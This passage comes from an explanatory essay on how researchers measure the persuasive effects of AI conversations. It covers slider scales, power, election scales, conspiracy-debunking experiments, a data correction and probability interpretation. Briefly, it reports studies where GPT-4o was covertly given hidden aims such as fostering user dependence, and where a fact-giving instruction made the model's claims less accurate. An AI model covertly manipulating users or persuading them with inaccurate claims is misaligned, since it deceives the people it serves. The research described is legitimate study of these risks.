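| Choose freely among all the strategies | 1.29 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) |
| Argue as in a debate | 1.97 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) |
| Say that others agree | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.04 (−0.39 to 0.47) |
| Tell stories | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) |
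| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) |
| Listen first, then argue | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) |

The instruction to give facts worked best on average and in three of the four sets of conversations. Its effect was 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. But when the newer GPT-4o had this instruction, automated fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. An agreement scale can't measure this difference, because a participant's score goes up by the same amount whether a true claim or a false one persuaded her.

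Personalization made little difference. In some conversations the model had the participant's first rating and written reasons, and in later experiments it sometimes also had details such as age, education and party. Over nearly 92,000 conversations, this information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64).

The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training, instruction and personalization was predicted to be the most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the policy, the average was 26.1 points in the 500 conversations and 15.2 overall. Opponents may be easier to persuade because they have heard fewer of the arguments for the policy, but they also start lower on the scale and so have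 more room to move up.

### Can a slider separate conditions one point apart?

A difference of half a point in an average can be meaningful even though people often choose round numbers on a slider, because an average can reveal changes smaller than any individual's rounding. Suppose everyone rounds to the nearest ten, and their attitudes are spread evenly along the scale. If all of them become one point more favourable, nine in ten will give the same answer as before, and one in ten will cross a rounding boundary and move up by ten points, so the average still rises by one.

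The number of participants limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. The standard errors in the *Levers* paper imply that post-test scores still have a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjustment for the pre-test. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 4,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 16,000 for a half-point difference. The personalization result is believable as an average because each side of the comparison had tens of thousands of conversations.

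Individual models had far fewer participants. Grok-3 scored 0.43 points higher than the older GPT-4o, the same size as the personalization effect, but only 974 people talked with the standard version of Grok-3. The interval for that difference runs from about −0.75 to 1.6, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was more persuasive. Among the instructions, giving facts clearly outperformed free choice, by 0.92 points or about four standard errors. The 0.11-point difference between free choice and debate is too small to distinguish from chance.

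Rankings can also change for reasons other than chance. "Listen first, then argue" lost 0.69 points in the second experiment (−1.68 to 0.29) and 3.47 in the third (−4.39 to −2.55). These intervals don't overlap, and the weighted average of −1.53 describes neither experiment well. The third experiment used only commercial models, so a strategy's value may well depend on which model uses it.

Demand effects could also produce a one-point difference if one instruction leads to a warmer conversation than another. The control group can't correct for this because it is the same for both instructions. Demand effects could explain a gap of half a point between two models, but are unlikely to explain a gap of three points.

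### Measuring preferences in elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Their main scale had a candidate at each end. In the American experiment, 0 meant a preference for Kamala Harris and 100 a preference for Donald Trump. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics, the scale ran from "strongly no" to "strongly yes".

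A two-candidate scale measures only how someone compares the candidates. Someone who admires both and someone who dislikes both will each answer 50. If a conversation improves a participant's opinion of both candidates equally, their answer won't change. The format suits an American presidential election, where most voters choose between two people. It suits the first round of a Polish presidential election less well because there are more candidates, and the researchers asked separately about voting in the first round and in a possible runoff.

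They also asked how likely people were to vote. Among Trump supporters, the median answer before the conversation was already 100%, so at least half of them could not give a higher one afterward. Those who talked with a pro-Trump model ended 2.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with a pro-Harris model (0.9 to 3.5). The difference was 4.0 points among people who began below 100 and 0.8 among those who began at 100. Since the second group could not go higher, their 0.8-point difference must come from answers falling further after the pro-Harris conversation.

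The Canadian results show how a ceiling can combine with regression to the mean. In the standard version of the conversation, a model arguing for Mark Carney didn't detectably change his supporters' likelihood of voting compared with a model arguing against him (0.45 points, −1.75 to 2.65). Lin and colleagues also divided his supporters by their first answer and measured how their answers changed after the conversation. Those who started below 100 rose by 5.4 points, and those who started at 100 fell by 1.2. Both changes were statistically significant, but this pattern could appear even if the model had no effect.

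#### What the reviewers asked

*Nature* published the referees' reports on an earlier version of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which covered the American election and the Massachusetts vote. One referee doubted that a shift of two or three points out of 100 would matter in a presidential campaign full of competing messages. This referee also asked for a correction for testing several outcomes at once, and noted that the study had not measured real behaviour such as turnout or donations. Another referee pointed out that a committed supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed 50.

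It matters whether people cross 50 on the scale, because large shifts by a few people would change more votes than tiny concessions by everyone. The published supplement includes relevant evidence from a separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day. Compared with the pro-Trump conversation, the pro-Harris conversation raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points (1.8 to 4.4). The pro-Trump conversation raised the share choosing Trump by 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4). In Canada, the corresponding increases were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 points for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre.

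Here a percentage point means one participant in a hundred. These figures are larger than the effect of either conversation alone because they compare two models arguing for opposite sides. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after the pro-Harris conversation, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump one. The American analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance. The figures also measure how people said they would vote that day, not how they actually voted.

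### When results on different scales can be compared

Multiplying by ten converts a result from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of 0 to 100. The shorter scale loses little precision. If answers are spread fairly evenly within each step, rounding adds a variance of about the step size squared, divided by 12. Each step on a scale of 0 to 10 equals ten points on the 100-point scale, so rounding adds a variance of about 8, or 3% of the roughly 256 that remained after adjustment in the *Levers* experiments. A seven-point scale would add about 9%, and a five-point scale about 20%. Many people round their slider answers anyway, so the true loss is probably smaller. A researcher with a few seconds of survey time to spare will usually gain more from a second question than from a finer scale.

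The conversion doesn't make two questions equivalent, though. The *Levers* effects of around nine points and the American election effects of two or three both come from scales that run from 0 to 100, but this doesn't show that AI is three times as persuasive about policies as about candidates. One scale measures support for a single policy and the other a choice between two people, and the participants lived in different countries and talked with different models. The threefold difference may still be roughly right, since people have usually thought more about Trump than about regulating private rents.

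When results are divided by their standard deviations, they also depend on how many questions were averaged, because averaging removes error and so reduces the standard deviation. In the Spearman-Brown example, the standard deviation was 30 for one question and 25.7 for the average of three. A nine-point effect would be 0.30 standard deviations in the first case and 0.35 in the second, even though opinion changed by the same amount.

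Points are comparable across studies if the studies ask about the same kind of object, label the ends of the scale in the same way, start with people of similar opinions and use the same kind of comparison group. Different papers rarely meet all four conditions. Comparisons within one experiment do, because random assignment gives every model the same questions and similar people. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, although their sample was not representative of the UK, the relative effects of different models and instructions probably carry over to other people even if the size of the effects doesn't.

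### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A researcher could avoid much of this trouble by asking participants directly whether the conversation changed their opinion. The question is easy to ask and needs no pre-test, but the answers are much less trustworthy.

In *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock examined questions such as "Does this information make you more or less supportive of the policy?" They found that people often report their current attitude instead of how it changed. Suppose Ruth opposed a lower speed limit before the conversation and opposes it just as much afterward. Asked if the conversation made her more or less supportive, she may say "less" to express her opposition. Supporters of the limit may similarly say "more". A researcher who took these answers literally would conclude that the model had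 made Ruth less supportive and the supporters more so.

Instead of asking people how much a piece of information changed their attitude, Graham and Coppock proposed asking what their attitude would have been if they hadn't known it. The researcher then subtracts this answer from their present attitude. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, this method was much less biased than asking about change. Participants must still work out what they would think if the conversation had never happened, which may be hard when they have just heard a good argument. A pre-test avoids this problem by recording their attitude before the conversation.

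Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much each participant's rating had changed, then showed the participant both ratings and asked for the reason behind any difference. These explanations can suggest what was persuasive, but the estimate of how much opinions changed still comes from the ratings.

Participants also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot." Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised this rating by 1.24 points (0.51 to 1.96), but it didn't detectably change how much people's opinions on the policy shifted. People can feel they learned a lot without changing their minds, so a researcher who had only asked what they got out of the conversation could easily have concluded that the training made the models more persuasive.

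## Ratings of whether a statement is true, and statements written for each participant

A truth rating concerns a factual claim, so a lower answer may be an improvement or a mistake.

Researchers studying conspiracy theories have difficulty choosing a claim for participants to rate. Most people asked about faked moon landings never believed in them, and those who do may have different versions in mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand therefore had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write a separate statement for each participant. Justin Dollman, who reanalysed their data in *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), considered this an important advance because earlier research on corrections had mostly used fixed material.

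### From a participant's own words to a number

Suppose Owen, who thinks NASA staged the moon landings, takes part in an experiment by Costello and colleagues. He first answers an open question. In the January 2024 experiment, the researchers asked participants to name a significant conspiracy theory that they found credible and compelling. In the February–March experiment, they explained that some theories attribute major events to secret plans, and asked whether participants found any of them compelling. Owen names the moon landings. On the next page, he sees his answer and a question about what evidence or events led him to this view. He writes that the flag seems to wave in the photographs, although there is no wind on the moon.

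The survey software sends both answers to GPT-4 Turbo, which condenses them into one sentence. *Just the Facts*, whose baseline condition closely replicates the 2024 procedure, includes the full instructions for this step. The model has to write a statement that the participant would accept, without judging it or calling it a conspiracy theory. The statement should give the basic claim and not focus on the evidence.

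Owen might then see the sentence "NASA staged the moon landings" above a slider from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with labels at 25 ("probably false"), 50 ("uncertain") and 75 ("probably true"). He rates how confident he is that the sentence is true, and this rating is the pre-test. He also answers a yes-or-no question about whether the AI summarised his view accurately.

The model that argues with Owen receives the sentence, his reasons and his rating, along with an instruction to persuade him that the theory is unsupported. His written reasons are his opening message, and three rounds of conversation follow. In 2024 the rounds took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Owen then rates the same sentence again.

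The wording around the slider can differ between the two ratings. In *Just the Facts*, the pre-test introduced the sentence as an AI summary, while the post-test reminded participants that they had suggested it themselves at the start. Some people may be reluctant to abandon a claim right after this reminder. Control participants saw the reminder too, but they had been given no reason to abandon their claim, so such reluctance would make the experiment underestimate persuasion.

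### Who counts as a believer

In the January experiment, everyone who passed a short writing test could finish the session, whatever they believed. Costello and colleagues used the answers from before the conversation to decide whose ratings to analyse. To be included, participants had to have described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated their statement at 50 or above, and the statement had to summarise their view accurately.

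GPT-4 Turbo judged whether an answer described a genuine conspiracy theory. The researchers tried three prompts and ran one of them on both the participant's own text and the summary, making four checks. All four classified the answer as a conspiracy theory in 60.2% of cases. The first author then coded 200 answers by hand, and the researchers used the prompt whose results best matched his. Agreement with his coding was 0.80 for that prompt and 0.71 and 0.56 for the other two, on a measure that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The choice of prompt therefore affected who counted as a believer.

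The wording of the open question probably matters even more. About 23% of the people who reached this step in the February–March experiment did not give a genuine theory, compared with 55% in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, which used the same classification prompt. The open question was nearly identical, but it had a new sentence telling participants that they could say they believed no such theory and still continue. Many apparently took that option. The second experiment removed the sentence and also used a more inclusive classification, and the figure fell to 20%.

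The midpoint cut-off is generous, since it admits someone who is exactly "uncertain".

The accuracy check excludes people who don't think the sentence they would be rating describes their view. If the model had written that NASA staged all its space missions, Owen might give that a low rating while still being certain that the moon landings were staged. Researchers haven't applied this check consistently. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, they excluded 88 people who said their summary was inaccurate. In the first, they kept such people, who made up 5.6% of participants in the conditions with the standard procedure.

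### The results of the 2024 experiments

The effects in the third row of this table are from before the authors corrected their data. The fourth row comes from a later analysis in *Just the Facts*.

| | January 2024 | February–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed, original paper | 774 | 1,553 |
| Screened sample, corrected data | 748 | 1,346 |
| Treatment effect in points, original | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
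| Treatment effect in points, later analysis | 17.0 (14.5 to 19.6) | 12.8 (10.9 to 14.8) |

Costello and colleagues made the later estimates while studying whether trust in AI affects persuasion. They used 753 people from the January experiment and 1,302 from the other experiment, and did not present the results as the official correction. The estimates still show that the effects barely change when the sample changes slightly.

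The paper is best known for finding that AI reduced conspiracy belief by about 20% of its starting rating. In the original figures, belief fell by 21.4% after the debunking conversation in January and by 19.4% in February–March. It also fell by 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups, and these declines are not subtracted from the 20%. In the January experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers also tried the procedure on participants from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive, and found a smaller effect of 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

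These numbers measure how far ratings fell, not whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The screening did not require a theory to be false. In the February–March experiment, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval, from −39 to 52, is too wide to tell us much about whether the model would talk people out of true beliefs. For the 30% of theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated least plausible, belief fell by 16.3 points (11.4 to 21.2). Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker, who assessed 128 claims from a set of example conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This makes it less likely that the model persuaded people with falsehoods.

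### The correction and what it says about screening

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, warning readers of possible problems while the editors investigated. Meagan Phelan, communications director of the *Science* journals, gave the reasons in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The screening rules in the paper differed from those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had left extraneous spliced rows in the public dataset. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice.

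*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the study's public data archive, has included corrected files since September 2026. The screened samples are now 748 and 1,346 people, and 2,044 of the 2,094 participants gave both ratings. The archive's summary still reports a reduction in belief of about 20%. The corrected analysis still uses the original code's standard errors, which assume that answers are equally spread out in both groups, although the paper described robust standard errors, which don't require that assumption. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effect.

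Some of the inconsistencies are visible in the authors' version of the paper. Subtracting the listed exclusions from the 1,190 people who began the January experiment leaves 753, but the paper gives 774. For the February–March experiment, the researchers wrote that they excluded people with inaccurate summaries, but they listed no such exclusions. About 9.4% of participants reported an inaccurate summary. Excluding that share of 1,553 people would remove about 146, which could explain most of the difference between 1,553 and the corrected sample of 1,346.

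Errors like these are easy to make with this instrument because the definition of a believer depends on several rules in the analysis code. If every participant rated the same statement, researchers could report the results for everyone. When each participant rates a statement written for them, a rating of 30 might come from someone who doubts the theory, someone who has no theory, or someone whose theory the model misunderstood. Researchers have to exclude some of these people, and each exclusion changes whom the average describes.

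Even a rule applied equally to both groups can change the size of the effect by admitting people who are easier or harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues tested this by keeping only the participants whose theories passed all four classification checks. The estimates rose from 16.8 to 17.2 points in January and from 12.3 to 13.9 in February–March, so loose classification had probably made the effect look slightly smaller.

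Researchers can make such errors easier to catch by publishing the code that turns the raw survey into the final sample, with a count at every step. The corrected archive includes a table that traces each response through the screening. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that journals should rerun authors' analyses from their data and code before publication. He also said that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. New experiments are more reassuring than a corrected analysis, because a faulty merge in the 2024 dataset can't affect them. The 13-point effect in *Just the Facts* is similar evidence, although it comes from the same research team.

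### Did people give up the theory or only a detail?

Even if the data are correct, a lower rating might not mean that a participant doubts the main claim. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo had summarised Owen's view as "NASA staged the moon landings, as shown by the flag waving where there is no wind." During the conversation, Owen learns from the model that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out, and he lowers his rating from 85 to 60. He may still think the landings were staged and only have stopped regarding the flag as good evidence.

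Costello and colleagues raise this objection to their own method in *Just the Facts*. It depends on four premises:

1. Participants set out their evidence before the model writes the statement.
2. The model includes some of that evidence in the statement.
3. People lower their rating of a combined statement when they lose confidence in the evidence, even if they still believe the theory.
4. The conversation undermines the evidence they gave.

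If all four hold, a lower rating may show only that Owen has conceded a detail.

The first premise is true by design. The fourth is at least partly true, since the researchers wanted the model to answer each person's reasons. The third is plausible because a sentence that makes two claims is true only if both are. But some people would probably ignore the detail and rate the theory, especially since participants in *Just the Facts* saw a note beside the pre-test slider saying that the question was about the original theory.

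The second premise is the hardest to judge. The standard instructions already tell the model not to focus on evidence, but Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the statements often included it. The statements averaged 32 words, which is easily long enough to include more than a bare claim.

A separate objection to the order of the questions is that writing out the evidence might change Owen's belief just before he rates it. If rehearsing his reasons made him temporarily more confident, his rating could fall back during the conversation, and the AI would seem to have persuaded him. If writing instead made him notice how little he knew about the photographs, his pre-test rating would be too low, and the fall would look smaller.

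The control group in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* answers part of this second objection. Control participants also wrote out their evidence before the pre-test, and their belief barely fell afterward. If writing had given them a temporary boost in belief that faded by itself, their belief would have fallen more. But the control group can't show whether writing out the evidence makes people easier to persuade. It also doesn't address the objection about details, because nobody challenged the control participants' evidence.

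### Changing the statement and the order of the questions

The first experiment of *Just the Facts* compared the baseline conversation with seven variations. Five changed what the AI wrote or how the researchers presented it, for example by telling participants the AI's aim in advance. The other two changed how the researchers measured beliefs.

In the abstracted-summary condition, the model was instructed not to mention the participant's evidence unless it was integral to the theory. The conversation was the same as in the baseline. In the belief-first condition, the model wrote the statement using only the participant's answer to the opening question. Participants rated the statement before they were asked for their evidence, which they gave before the conversation began.

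| | Baseline | Abstracted summary | Belief first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 333 | 164 | 137 |
| Fall in belief, in points | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| Difference from baseline, adjusted for the pre-test | – | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Share ending below 50, among those who began above it | 16.5% | 19.0% | 20.3% |

Belief fell slightly more in the abstracted-summary condition than in the baseline. If people had conceded only details, removing the details from the statement should have removed most of the effect. Almost a fifth of the people who had rated an abstracted statement above 50 rated it below 50 after the conversation, which is hard to explain as conceding a detail, such as one about a flag.

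Each comparison involved few people and had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six points, or 55% of the baseline effect. If the order of the questions changed the result by three points, the experiment would probably not have detected it. Detecting a difference that small would take about four times as many participants.

The intervals show which differences remain plausible given the results, whereas power describes what an experiment was likely to detect. For the abstracted summary, the interval includes losses of only up to 1.6 points, or about 15% of the baseline effect, so details in the statement are unlikely to account for a large part of the fall. For the belief-first condition, the interval includes losses of up to 4.9 points, or 45% of the baseline effect. The evidence is therefore much stronger against the objection about details than against the one about order.

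A critic could reply that the abstracted summary was too weak a test. The standard instructions already discouraged evidence, so the two sets of statements may have been very similar, and would then have produced similar results whether or not the objection is right. But if the standard statements seldom contained evidence, the objection is also weaker, because its second premise was seldom true and few people could have lowered their ratings merely by conceding a detail.

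The belief-first condition has other problems. Participants still gave some reasons before the pre-test, because the opening question asked them to explain why they found their theory compelling. The statements were shorter, averaging 22 words, but could still include evidence from that answer. The detailed evidence question now came between the two ratings, so the measured fall included any change that question caused. Separating that change from the conversation's effect would require a control group that answered the questions in the same order, and this experiment had none.

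Pre-test ratings show more directly what writing out the evidence does. They averaged 82.5 in the belief-first condition and 80.5 in the baseline, a difference of 2.0 points (−1.0 to 5.0), which is compatible with no effect. If writing out the evidence did change belief, it more likely lowered it slightly than raised it, so there is little sign that it inflated the starting point.

Screening also complicates both comparisons. In this experiment, the software assigned people to conditions before they described their theories, so the wording of a statement could affect who passed the cut-off of 50. Only 96 people in the whole experiment failed it, which limits the possible bias. The researchers also excluded 47 people in the abstracted-summary and belief-first conditions because a technical fault prevented their classification.

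In another condition of the same experiment, the instructions forbade the model to use evidence or reasoned argument, and belief fell by just 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3). This result suggests that evidence accounts for most of the effect. It doesn't settle the question, because evidence would matter as much if people were conceding only the details it refuted.

### A check with questions written in advance

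The January 2024 experiment included ratings that avoid both objections. Before anyone described a theory, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire, the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, and participants rated them again after the conversation. For 303 people, the theory they later chose closely matched one of these items. They first rated that item before writing anything about their evidence, and its wording couldn't contain their personal reasons.

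Among these 303 people, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the matching item by 12.0 points relative to the control conversation (7.5 to 16.6). The effect for the whole January sample, measured with personal statements, was 16.8 points. Both figures are from before the correction.

This is probably the best evidence in the 2024 paper that people changed their view of the theory itself. It doesn't show that personal statements exaggerate persuasion by five points, because the 303 people may have differed from the rest, and a ready-made item fits a person's view less closely than a sentence written for them. The order of the ratings also weakens the check. After the conversation, participants rated their personal statement and then the questionnaire, so someone who had just lowered the first rating may have lowered the second to be consistent.

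The rest of the questionnaire covered theories the conversation hadn't discussed. After removing items that overlapped with each person's chosen theory, the researchers found that average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Someone who had only conceded a point about a flag would have little reason to doubt other conspiracies. But people trying to please the researchers might well lower all their ratings, so this result is weaker evidence than the changes on the matching items.

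The control group also shows that selecting believers can exaggerate the effect of debunking. When the researchers counted only items that a participant had initially rated above 50, belief in the control group fell by 3.3 points, although it rose when they counted every item. Belief in the debunking group fell by 9.4 points on the same measure, so about a third of that drop would have happened without debunking.

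### Personal statements or the same questions for everyone?

The questionnaire would have been a poor replacement for personal statements. Its 15 items cover the most popular theories, but only 303 of the 774 participants (about 39%) chose a theory that closely matched one of them. Ratings across the items averaged 38.6, so most people were rating many claims they already doubted, which left little belief for an AI to reduce.

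A disadvantage of personal statements is that the same rating can mean different things for different people. Suppose one participant's statement is "The CIA murdered President Kennedy" and another's is "The government has not released everything it knows about Kennedy's death," and both participants' ratings fall from 80 to 60. The first has become less sure of an extraordinary accusation, and the second less sure of a modest claim that could easily be true. The statements could differ partly because the summarising model made one person's view sound bolder than it was.

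This doesn't invalidate the treatment effect, because each person rates the same sentence twice and random assignment spreads bold and modest sentences evenly across the groups. But the variation in wording is a problem when researchers compare different kinds of people or theories. If belief in stolen elections fell less than belief in hidden aliens, the reason might be the strength of the evidence, the believers' attachment to their theory, or how the model phrased the statements.

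Grouping the statements by topic helps only partly. Costello and colleagues used software to sort them by similarity of meaning, and 594 of them, or 29%, didn't fit into any group. The largest group, on the Kennedy assassination, had 310. The treatment effect did not differ significantly between types of theory. The original estimates were 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 American election and 11.8 for the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if everyone had rated identical sentences, a gap that small would be weak evidence about which theory is harder to debunk.

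Fixed questions also let researchers include true claims. The January questionnaire added three real conspiracies, including MK Ultra and the tobacco industry's, to test whether the conversation made people better at telling true from false or just more doubtful of everything. The gap between ratings of true and false theories widened by 1.5 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (−0.04 to 2.95), which is encouraging but inconclusive. With personal statements, which are nearly always false, an AI that taught people to doubt everything would look just as successful as one that taught them to weigh evidence.

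Researchers can use both kinds of question, but rating fixed statements may influence what participants write about their own beliefs. In the January experiment, 72.2% of participants endorsed a conspiracy theory of their own after completing the questionnaire, compared with 64.6% in the February–March experiment, which didn't include it. Costello and colleagues had suspected that reading the questionnaire's 15 theories might bring some to mind, but they also changed the wording of the open question, so the comparison can't show whether removing the questionnaire caused the drop. A future experiment could give the questionnaire at the start to a randomly chosen half of the participants. This would provide ratings of the fixed statements before anyone described a theory, and would show whether the questionnaire changes which theories people name or how strongly they believe them.

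## Asking for probabilities

Suppose Owen rates "NASA staged the moon landings" at 80 out of 100. A researcher can treat this rating as a credence, meaning that Owen thinks there is an 80% chance the claim is true, only if three conditions hold. The claim must be definitely true or false, Owen must be willing to rate its denial at 20, and a rating of 50 must mean that he finds the claim and its denial equally likely, not simply that he doesn't know. With a credence, unlike an ordinary rating, the researcher can calculate how strong the evidence against the theory would have to be to bring Owen down to 60.

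### Does a truth rating qualify?

The claim about the moon landings is either true or false, and so is a forecast such as "Injuries on this town's roads will fall next year", since the figures will eventually settle it. People can express uncertainty about either as a probability, but they may think about the two in different ways. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* contrasts uncertainty about a random draw at bingo, where people imagine how things could turn out, with uncertainty about a crime, where they weigh what they know.

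Some statements are too vague for people to give them a probability. "The government hides the truth about vaccines" could be true of one document and false of another. A person who rates it at 70 may mean that it is largely true, not that it is 70% likely to be true.

To be coherent, Owen must rate the denial, "NASA did not stage the moon landings", at 20. Researchers rarely find out whether participants would do this, because they ask only about the claim. The slider in the conspiracy experiments has matching labels on its two halves, so a coherent person could use it as a probability scale. A simple check would be to ask a random half of the participants to rate the denial instead. If the two groups' average ratings added up to 115 instead of 100, something other than belief, such as a habit of agreeing, would be raising the ratings.

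People can also give incoherent probabilities when one claim includes another. *Touching beliefs* asked people how likely they were to go to market within two days and within two weeks. The longer period includes the shorter one, so its probability can't be lower, yet 9.3% of the answers were inconsistent.

The midpoint is the weakest part of the usual truth rating. In the conspiracy experiments its label was "uncertain", which describes both someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced and someone who has never thought about the matter. Using 50 for "no idea" is also incoherent when there are more than two possibilities. If Ruth doesn't know which of four junctions has the most accidents and answers 50 for each, her probabilities add up to 200%.

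Researchers can at least make sure everyone uses the midpoint the same way. In *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, participants judged 50 general-knowledge statements and were told to choose 50% if they had no idea. But someone who knows nothing about a statement and someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced would still give the same number. A truth rating is therefore a rough guide to a credence, and calculations that treat it as exact need some support from checks like these.

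### When one slider measures both agreement and truth

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a slider that is harder to interpret. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in conversations of five to ten turns. In some versions the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants answered "To what extent do you believe this statement?" on a slider from "strongly disagree / definitely false" to "strongly agree / definitely true".

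People sometimes disagree with a statement that they think is true. One of the statements was "Overworking can improve life outcomes". A participant might accept that this is true, because a few people have worked too hard and become rich, but still dislike the attitude behind it. She could reasonably put the slider near the top to show that she thinks the statement is true, or near the bottom to show that she disagrees with it. If she moves from 30 to 60 after the conversation, she may have learned something about careers, become fonder of hard work, or read the question differently.

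Another statement was "Companies generally act in users' best interests". Counting good and bad companies wouldn't settle whether this is true, because people disagree about what "generally" and "best interests" mean. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their statements are open to interpretation, but argue that this is realistic because real-life manipulation often concerns ambiguous beliefs. That is a fair defence of the choice of topics, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities, and a change on this slider can't show how much evidence a person has accepted.

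The main result is that ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts both rises and falls as positive, and the median change was close to zero. Random error alone can produce a large average of this kind. If nobody's belief changed but each answer had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two answers would still differ by about 11 points on average.

### What a rating of certainty adds

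Shen and colleagues also asked, "How confident are you in your belief?", with a second slider from "not at all" to "extremely". This question can add information even for a factual claim, where the first rating already shows how sure a person is, because two people can have the same credence but very different amounts of evidence for it.

Suppose Ruth knows of five towns that lowered their speed limit, and injuries fell in three of them. A traffic engineer has records from 100 such towns, and injuries fell in 60. Both say there is a 60% chance that injuries will fall in the next town to lower its limit. Then they hear about five more towns, and injuries fell in none of them. If each uses the share of known towns where injuries fell, Ruth's estimate drops to 3 in 10, or 30%, while the engineer's drops to 60 in 105, or 57%. A good certainty rating would have shown beforehand that Ruth's estimate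 was easier to change.

The two ratings can therefore move separately. An AI might show Ruth the engineer's records, which would leave her credence at 60% but make her much more certain of it. Or it might persuade her to go from 60% to 85% while also showing her how unreliable accident figures are, which would make her less certain. A researcher who looked only at the belief slider would see no effect in the first case and a clear success in the second, even though Ruth's new opinion may change again when she hears another argument.

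The certainty question is useful only if participants understand it this way. Many may think it asks how far their first answer is from the midpoint, in which case the second slider adds no information. Researchers can check for this at the pre-test by measuring how closely certainty follows distance from 50. If the claim is factual, combinations such as a belief of 50 with a certainty of 90 are informative, because they probably come from people who are sure that the evidence is balanced. If the slider also measures agreement, they may come from people who are firmly neutral.

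"Confidence" can also mean trust in somebody else. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city with a flood-barrier project and a group of experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. They asked 407 people in Britain to rate their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100, before and after a chat with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against it. The plain version of the assistant reduced confidence the most. Making it warmer, or having it refer to the person's job or hobbies, each weakened the effect by about seven points, but an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The versions did not detectably differ in their effect on people's decisions. After the chat, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it, depending on the version.

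By design, neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. A fall in confidence from 70 to 50 is a real result in this experiment, but it does not mean that the probability of some claim fell from 70% to 50%.

### Equal moves in points, unequal moves in evidence

If an answer is a credence, it implies odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Bayes' rule describes how a coherent person revises these odds on receiving new evidence:

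odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the model shows Owen a technical document describing the rod that held out the Apollo flag. He thinks such a document would have a 30% chance of existing if the landings were staged, and an 80% chance if they were real. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so his odds that the landings were staged fall from 4 to 1.5, and his credence falls from 80% to 60%.

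Suppose the same document reaches someone who is 99% sure of the claim and gives the evidence the same weight as Owen did. Her odds fall from 99 to about 37, which is still a credence of 97.4%. Her answer has fallen by less than two points, while Owen's fell by 20. To bring her down to 95%, the evidence would have to multiply her odds by 19/99, or about 0.19.

The last column of this table uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so evidence of a given strength changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever probability a person starts with.

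| Change in credence | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
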